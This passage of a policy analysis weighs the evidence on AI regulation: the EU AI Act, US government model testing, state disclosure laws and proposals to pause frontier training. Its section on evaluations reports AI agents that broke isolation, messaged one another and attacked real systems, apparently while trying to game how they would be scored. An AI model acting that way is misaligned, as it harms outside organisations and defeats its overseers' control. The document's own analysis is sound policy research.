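Most of these studies use the United States for comparison, but the GDPR also affected American companies. It applies to companies outside Europe that serve customers there, such as a Canadian online shop that delivers to Europe, and some international companies applied its standards everywhere because that was cheaper than running two systems. If American firms also cut back on data, a difference-in-differences estimate understates the effect in Europe and leaves out the benefit to Americans. If investment moved from Europe to the United States, the estimate overstates the effect on European investment. Spillover can therefore make the GDPR look better or worse than it was.

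Researchers have several ways to reduce the problem. Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals. One study in Johnson's review used travel websites with separate national versions, and another compared websites with their own records from the year before. These choices make the comparison cleaner but exclude many of the companies that people most want to know about.

Spillover would be even harder to avoid in a study of frontier models. Developers usually train one model and sell it worldwide. If the AI Act makes a developer find and fix a dangerous flaw, Americans get the safer model too. Comparing harm in Europe and the United States would then show no effect, even if the law had greatly reduced harm in both places.

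### The AI Act so far

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models describes ways to comply.

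The European Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Only the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). This should prevent the kind of dispute between national regulators that led a court to overturn Italy's fine against OpenAI.

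The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. A developer with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million, but if it sees only a 1 per cent chance of paying that, the expected penalty is €6 million. The GDPR's record shows why a law shouldn't be judged by its maximum fine. Of the 1,279 fines on one public list by September 2022, most were for €10,000 or less, although the seven largest all went to big technology companies.

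It is too early to judge the AI Act by its enforcement decisions. The Commission opened its case against X over Grok under a different law in January 2026 and had not ruled by early December. At that pace, a case opened on the first day of the AI Office's new powers would not produce a ruling before June 2027. Public decisions are also only part of a regulator's influence, since a developer might change a model in response to a request for documents, without any formal finding.

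The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education, haven't started. Companies will have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The postponement does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

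### Is the AI Act to blame for late launches?

Some of the best-known delays to AI products in Europe happened before the AI Act became law, so they don't support critics' argument that late or missing products show the Act is doing harm. Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude had both reached Europe, late, by then, and Italy used the GDPR to block ChatGPT.

Competition law has also delayed products. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. It later released the features there on Macs several months before iPhones. The Digital Markets Act covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, while the AI Act doesn't distinguish between the two, so competition law explains the gap much better than the AI Act does.

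Comparing Britain with the EU could help researchers separate the effects of the three laws. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, but it has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act. If a product is late in both places, the likely cause is privacy law or something unrelated to regulation, such as a shortage of computing power. If it is late only in the EU, one of the other two laws is a more likely cause. A researcher could record these delays for every major AI product and check whether they grew after August 2025. Companies' explanations are weaker evidence, because a company that opposes a law has a reason to blame it.

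### Costs, investment and safety documents

Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of complying with the GDPR at from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. These figures overstate the law's effect if companies include work they would have done anyway, such as improving security.

For the AI Act's high-risk duties, a simple formula for the extra cost is

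N × h × c × (1 − b)

where N is the number of AI systems, h is the share that are high-risk, c is the cost of full compliance for one system, and b is the share of that work companies would do without the law. Suppose there are 100,000 systems and compliance costs €100,000 for each. If every system is high-risk and all the work is extra, the total is €10 billion. If only 10 per cent are high-risk and companies would have done half the work anyway, it is €500 million. Two analysts can agree on the cost per system and still produce totals that differ by a factor of 20. Estimates that assume the duties began in August 2026 now also start too early, although companies that had already prepared won't get their money back.

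Investment trends are just as easy to misread. Jia, Jin and colleagues report that venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States. Most of that decade came before the AI Act, so the law can't explain most of the gap. If the gap has widened since 2024, the cause could be a boom in funding for American AI developers rather than any change in Europe. It would be more useful to compare European start-ups that make high-risk systems with those that make other kinds of AI.

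The AI Act's supporters face a similar problem in showing that the Code of Practice improved developers' safety documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the Code's safety chapter with eight other sets of rules, proposals and commitments. All of them call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks. Twenty leading companies had already agreed to do this in Seoul in May 2024, and some US states have since passed similar laws. A developer that publishes a safety framework in 2026 could be following any of these, or doing what it would have done anyway.

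The Code's effect on developers is easier to test by looking at its unusual requirements. The EU's rules cover risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, that the US state bills leave out. If developers began reporting on manipulation after the Code appeared, while their reporting on biological weapons changed little, the Code would be a likely cause. More reporting doesn't by itself make a model safer, so researchers would also need to check whether developers had added tests or safeguards.

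The Commission's other code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Signing the code shows interest, but researchers could measure its results more directly by checking how many AI-generated images carry a label.

### What the postponement could reveal

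The GDPR began to apply to every company in the EU on the same day, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will now take effect in two stages. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants must comply from 2 December 2027, while those that build high-risk AI into regulated products, such as toys, have until 2 August 2028. For eight months, researchers can compare European companies that have the new duties with others that don't. If launches fall in the first group in December and in the second group the following August, the law is a likely cause, since a general slump would probably affect both at the same time. Physical products take longer to develop than software, so the comparison would need several years of earlier data to show how the two groups normally differ.

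Researchers can also use the delay to test whether companies were holding back high-risk systems in anticipation of the August 2026 deadline. If they were, launches of those systems should have picked up after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Suppose that quarterly launches rose from 40 to 52 for high-risk systems and from 100 to 120 for other AI. Those are increases of 30 per cent and 20 per cent, so the delay would account for an estimated 10 percentage points of the growth in high-risk launches.

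*The Short-Run Effects* found that the GDPR affected investment much less between its enactment in 2016 and its application in 2018 than it did afterwards. The exception was consumer-facing start-ups, whose deals had already fallen significantly before 2018. If AI companies behave similarly, most of the effect of the high-risk duties will appear only after December 2027. A small effect at this stage would therefore not show that the duties cost companies little.

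According to Lawfare, the Commission's proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and testing arrangements were ready. Companies may have been struggling most where the standards were least advanced, which would bias a comparison with other kinds of AI. Companies that expect another postponement may also put off their preparations, which would weaken the duties' effect when they officially start to apply.

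If the duties work, the people they are meant to protect will wait another 16 months for that protection. Nobody will automatically collect the data needed to measure what they lose. A business database may record when a recruitment tool was launched, but not which qualified applicants it wrongly rejected. Researchers would have to measure such errors before December 2027, both in high-risk systems and in similar systems not classed as high-risk, and again once the duties apply.

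## Government testing and disclosure rules

Governments can also leave an AI model on the market and ask for information about it. Public agencies in Britain and the United States test frontier models before release, and three US states have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans, report incidents or hire auditors. These measures burden users and companies less than blocking a model or forcing its withdrawal, but they protect people only if someone acts on the information.

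### Testing before release

The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in 2026. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so every major US developer of frontier models now takes part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or no safeguards. Testing these versions shows what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but testers need the finished product to find out how easily the safeguards fail.

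President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second scheme, limited to cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which officials help to choose. The order rules out a compulsory licence. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

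Outsiders know very little about how the scheme works. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not release the document or disclose the measures testers would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check the assessments.

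The test questions are worth keeping secret because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. That reason doesn't apply to how many models the government has tested, how long each review took or what developers changed afterwards. Without that information, nobody outside the government can tell whether the scheme helps.

Developers may decline to take part, which makes this a borderline case of an outside intervention. But refusing now looks risky after what happened to Fable 5. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both received the government's go-ahead before releasing their latest models widely. The White House denied approving or disapproving OpenAI's decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies that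 had fallen out with the administration. His warning is hard to dismiss given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

CAISI may also be too small for its job. Axios reports that it has a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan.

### Would the developer have found the flaw anyway?

The usual argument for outside testing is that testers find flaws and developers fix them. CAISI says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gives no example of a developer fixing a flaw.

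The Fable 5 case is an example, though the tester was a company rather than a government. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak by 11 June 2026, and Anthropic had trained a classifier against it by 1 July. Government and private testers had spent a long time on the model before its release, so even thorough testing can miss a weakness that a new team finds almost immediately.

A fix counts as a benefit of outside testing only if someone would otherwise have exploited the flaw before the developer found and fixed it. Counting fixes can therefore overstate the benefit. Suppose testers report ten flaws and the developer fixes them all. If its own staff would have found six of them before release, and no attacker would ever have found another two, the testing prevented attacks through only two of the ten.

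Testers could estimate the missing number with a method that biologists use to count fish. The developer's team and the outside team each search for flaws and write down what they find before they compare lists. If the first team finds A flaws, the second finds B, and C appear on both lists, the estimated total is

A × B / C

Suppose the developer finds 20 flaws and the outsiders find 10. If eight of the ten are also on the developer's list, the outsiders have added two. The estimated total is then 25, so about three flaws remain undiscovered. If only two are on both lists, the outsiders have added eight, but the estimated total is 100 and about 72 remain undiscovered. A small overlap therefore means that outside testing is valuable and that the model still has many undiscovered flaws.

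The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate would still be far more informative than a count of fixes, and it would require almost nothing beyond keeping the teams' lists separate.

A count of fixes also leaves out flaws that testers missed and flaws that they reported but the developer ignored. Developers have little reason to publicise either. The count can also make testing look less effective than it is, because a company that knows outsiders will examine its model may fix the obvious problems first, leaving fewer for testers to find.

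### Evaluations that broke into real systems

Testing can itself cause harm. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the US government completed its testing framework only weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies.

The largest breach came during a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's agents. Between 11 and 13 July, they attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack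 on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Code from one model ran on 15 systems. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, Reuters reported.

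OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A halt prevents another breach, but while it lasts, developers and governments learn less about what new models can do. Better isolation would avoid this trade-off if it could be made reliable.

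Developers test hacking abilities for their own reasons, so most of this harm would probably have occurred without any government programme. A government adds to the risk if it asks for more tests, or for tests with weaker safeguards, and reduces it if it makes developers isolate their tests properly. The added risk is easy to underestimate because one mistake can affect many evaluations. If each evaluation has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $5 million breach, the expected harm is only $10,000 per evaluation. But if a developer uses one faulty template for 100 evaluations, the breaches will happen together, and even a long record without breaches will not have revealed the danger.

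### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also send the state an assessment of the risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months. When they release a model, they must publish their risk assessment results and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

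New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois has approved a third law, SB 315. CSIS compares their terms:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
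| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement before their bills became law. Both laws cover developers that have annual revenue of at least $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. CSIS found only three such models, from xAI and OpenAI, using public estimates from May 2026. But Anthropic has also published a compliance framework, which suggests that the estimates miss some models or that a company may comply without being required to.

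California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the largest.

SB 53 may have changed little at first for developers that were already disclosing safety information. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a company complies if it already puts the required information in its system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were close to existing industry practice, while more demanding bills failed. This makes it harder to tell whether the laws led developers to publish the documents that now exist. The laws are more likely to affect less careful developers, or to have an effect later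 if a company that would have stopped publishing has to continue.

CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Repeating that count would show whether the other four had started reporting such tests after SB 53 took effect, but not whether SB 53 was the reason, because the EU's rules on the same risks had begun to apply in August 2025.

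### Promises that change without notice

A published safety framework is useful only if readers can tell when its promises change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He checked whether the developer's own account of each revision would tell a reader what had changed and in which direction.

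Developers failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes to their commitments. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a vague mention of the commitment, or of the group it belongs to, counts as notice. About three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. That difference could mean that companies prefer not to mention bad news, though the figures can't establish motive.

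Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The figure also shifts between 64 and 30 per cent depending on what counts as telling the reader, though that choice does not affect the finding that most changes were weakenings.

SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong requirement, because a company can explain why it revised a document without listing the promises it dropped. Anthropic avoids this problem in its main safety policy by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. But its separate compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the first three are no longer on the company's site, so readers cannot check the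 framework's list of changes against the earlier texts.

That framework also contains some of the better evidence that SB 53 changed anything. Its promise to explain material updates within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly, so the law very probably caused the promise. But this change to a document doesn't show whether Anthropic tests its models any differently.

Evidence from Europe is similar. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 model descriptions on Hugging Face that cited the EU's AI Act. In 1,128 of them, the publisher mostly gave a short statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, without explaining how the model complied. Some publishers may have complied without naming the Act, so these figures don't measure the compliance rate. *MÖVE* (2026), a German assessment of models for public-sector use, found that companies that had signed the EU's Code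 of Practice scored only marginally higher on transparency than non-signatories. Signatories did better mainly on topics such as intended use and licensing. They did little better on training data and copyright, which are closer to the purpose of the rules.

### Hiring tools and election campaigns

Older disclosure laws cover many more organisations, which should make their effects easier to measure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a study of that law, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that compliance with disclosure laws is sparse.

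An employer that publishes no audit may be breaking the law, but it may instead not use a tool the law covers, or have concluded that the law's definition excludes the tool it uses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employers publish an audit. If 60 of the 1,000 use a covered tool, 83 per cent of those comply. If 600 do, only 8 per cent comply. A regulator that doesn't know which employers use covered tools therefore can't tell from the published audits whether the law is working.

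Gueorguieva and colleagues studied laws that 26 US states passed between 2019 and 2025 to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require campaigns to label it. They listed 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025 and collected what text and images they could find from the candidates' websites, X posts and emails. They used AI detectors to estimate how much of each campaign's content was AI-generated, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared candidates who ran after their state's law took effect with candidates who ran in the same state before it did and with candidates elsewhere in the same year.

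| Candidates | Estimated difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The estimates are on a transformed scale, so −0.035 does not mean 3.5 percentage points. The study found no clear difference when it pooled all candidates. The federal result is statistically significant, but if the laws had no effect at any level of office, at least one of three independent tests would still be significant about one time in seven. States also passed their laws on different dates, which can bias this method. Gueorguieva and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour.

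In another model, which did not compare each state with its own past, candidates subject to a ban used about 15 per cent more AI content than those under no law, and candidates subject to a labelling rule used about 6 per cent more. States where campaigns already used a lot of AI may have been more likely to legislate, so these figures do not show that bans encourage its use.

Detection errors also weaken the evidence. In a trial on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, the image detector wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 that were not, or roughly 10 per cent. At that rate, it would have flagged roughly 10 per cent of campaign images even if no campaign had used AI, but it flagged only 6.1 per cent. Its mistakes must have been rarer on campaign images, but they could still account for much of the total. Random mistakes of this kind also make differences between candidates harder to detect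 and can hide a real effect.

The laws may have worked in ways the study did not measure. Nearly all the labelling rules cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. A law could stop every deceptive fake without changing the amount of routine AI-written text. The study also left out video, where some of the most damaging fakes would appear.

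The researchers found one AI disclosure on the campaign websites and none on 505 posts whose images the detector had flagged. Most of those posts may not have needed a label. But Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment in which voters who saw an AI disclosure found the candidate less authentic and trustworthy, which gives candidates a reason not to disclose. If disclosing AI use loses votes and nobody can reliably detect a missing label, the rule mainly penalises candidates who obey it.

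### When information leads to action

The same problem affects the safety laws. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for making developers disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because the company's written reports can be used against it later. That deterrent depends on someone discovering the truth. If a company sees a 5 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of a misleading report is $50,000, which is unlikely to worry a company with $500 million in revenue. Damage to its reputation might worry it, but that also depends on someone discovering that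 the report was misleading.

The Illinois law has a better chance of changing what developers do than a law that only requires publication, because its whistleblower protection and outside audits make problems more likely to be discovered. An audit can still produce nothing but a report if the developer chooses an undemanding auditor and nobody has to respond to the findings. The most useful thing an auditor could publish is a list of what the company changed because of the audit.

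Incident reports can help even if no regulator punishes anyone. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations went back to April, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If someone had noticed the first breach and warned other developers, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own isolation before July. But a reporting deadline has no effect until a company knows what its models have done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A rule that made developers monitor their evaluations would therefore help more than a shorter deadline would.

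Sharing information can also prevent a harmful intervention. An anonymous source told Axios that the government might not have imposed export controls on Fable 5 if officials and companies had already agreed how to rate the severity of jailbreaks. This is one person's guess, and officials had other worries about Anthropic. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, including whether users could get past a model's safeguards, but Trump scrapped that requirement. If the source is right, a light reporting requirement might have spared users an eighteen-day shutdown, a benefit that would not appear in a list of repaired flaws.

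To learn more about what the Illinois audits achieved, researchers could ask each developer to seal a list of known flaws before the auditor arrives, then count how many of the auditor's findings were new and how many the company had fixed six months later. Comparing Illinois with other states would not reveal the audits' effects, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

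## Proposals for a mandated pause in frontier training

Unlike testing and disclosure rules, a mandated pause would temporarily stop developers from building more capable models. No government had imposed one by early December 2026, so the evidence is indirect and comes from economic models, research pauses in biology, and short voluntary halts by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### From an open letter to a bill

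In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major developer stopped.

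Later proposals replaced the fixed period with a condition. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, suggested that a developer halt certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would halt similar work, and all would resume once they had adequate safeguards. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support.

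According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

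Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with bills that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Developers could not deploy unreleased systems either. People who recklessly broke some provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Neither bill has become law.

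The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's and New York's disclosure laws. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, the model named in the 2023 letter, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the pause would cover models as old as that one. Read literally, the ban on modifying them would also stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. The pause has no end date, so slow hiring would prolong it, and anyone who wanted a permanent ban would have a reason to delay appointments.

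Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants the law to slow development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for independent evaluators inside every frontier company, limits agreed among democracies and, if possible, coordination with China. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His plan would still let regulators block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk and stop developers from passing certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

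OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Some critics object to the controls in Amodei's plan, and others think they are too weak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, says that the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could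 switch it off. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) writes that he thinks Amodei's measures are hopelessly weak and wants development to stop.

### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Häggström mainly criticizes a rule that Anthropic has adopted for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

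Häggström supposes that six generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs

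w × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress at the new speed. With a model that makes research 50 per cent faster, a 14-day wait costs about five days and a 90-day wait costs 30. With one that triples the speed, they cost about nine and 60. The rule therefore has most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is what Amodei wants, but even the longer wait leaves research running.

### What the extra time could buy

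The most common argument for a pause is that it gives safety research time to catch up. Amodei thinks this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

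A pause would help safety research only if researchers could do that work without the next model. If the most dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable systems, they could spend a year solving the wrong problem. Developers would also have to use the time for safety. A developer barred from large training runs might instead put its staff to work on cheaper ways to train, so that it could move faster afterwards.

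Governments could use a pause to hire evaluators and write rules, provided they didn't put off the work. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses the risk of delay by tying the end of the pause to the new department's readiness, though the department could be fully staffed and still lack competence.

A pause could also give people time to repair software before more capable AI can attack it. This assumes that defenders use the time and that attackers' tools do not keep improving. If only American companies paused, criminals could still download better open-weight models from elsewhere. Repairs can also fail to reach users even when there is time. In October, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had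 fixed the cause in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users went eight months without the repair.

### Chips that pile up, and other ways to fail

A pause in training does not by itself stop companies from buying chips or testing ideas on small models. If they do both during a year-long pause, then when it ends they can start the same training run they would have been ready for without it. The pause would delay the models due that year but hardly any later ones, and the first new model would be a much bigger step up from the last. People who study AI policy often call this accumulated hardware an "overhang".

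The growth rates used earlier for chip controls allow a rough estimate of the lasting delay from a pause. At those rates, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (4.2-fold from larger training runs times 3.1-fold from better algorithms). If the effective compute available for the next run grows only r-fold during a one-year pause, the lasting delay is 1 − ln(r)/ln(13) years.

| What continues during a one-year pause | Effective compute of the first run afterwards, compared with the last run before | Lasting delay |
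|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and small-scale research | 13 times | None |
| Chip purchases only | 4.2 times | 5.3 months |
| Small-scale research only | 3.1 times | 6.7 months |
| Neither | The same | 12 months |

A developer that normally releases two major models a year would scale up about 3.6 times with each one. In the first row's scenario, it would take almost exactly two of these steps at once, without testing a model in between. The calculation assumes companies keep buying chips at the usual rate. Investors might refuse to pay for chips that nobody could use for training, but companies also need chips to serve customers, so purchases would probably not stop. A regulator could prevent the jump by also limiting chips, or by requiring developers to stop for tests at fixed points as they scaled up again.

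A pause that bound only US companies could also let rivals catch up. Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so a six-month pause might end the American lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have less capable models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This argument requires Chinese progress to depend heavily on American progress. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap, which suggests that it partly does, but the US could still lose the other half of its lead.

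A pause might shift work to less careful developers. A company that ignored the pause, or operated where it did not apply, would gain customers and perhaps staff. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of scarce chips in buildings that are hard to hide, which limits how quickly anyone could relocate it, but people and algorithms can move much faster than data centres. The risk is greater under a low compute threshold, because many more companies could train models above it and regulators would have to watch all of them.

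More people will also die during a delay if advanced AI would speed up medicine. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. How much a pause would harm patients depends on whether such cures need new models. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models, and if most hospitals have barely begun to do so, a year without a better one may do patients fairly little harm.

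### Jones: growth against extinction

Three formal models weigh these gains and losses, and they disagree because they assume the danger arises at different points. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Society can switch it off at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger.

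Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones sets it at 6 to begin with. Another year of AI adds g years' worth of consumption and risks losing v with probability δ, so society should continue as long as

g > δ × v, or v < g/δ = 10

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. v then rises by the same amount as the logarithm of consumption, and takes 40 years of 10 per cent growth to go from 6 to 10. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so v reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

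| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

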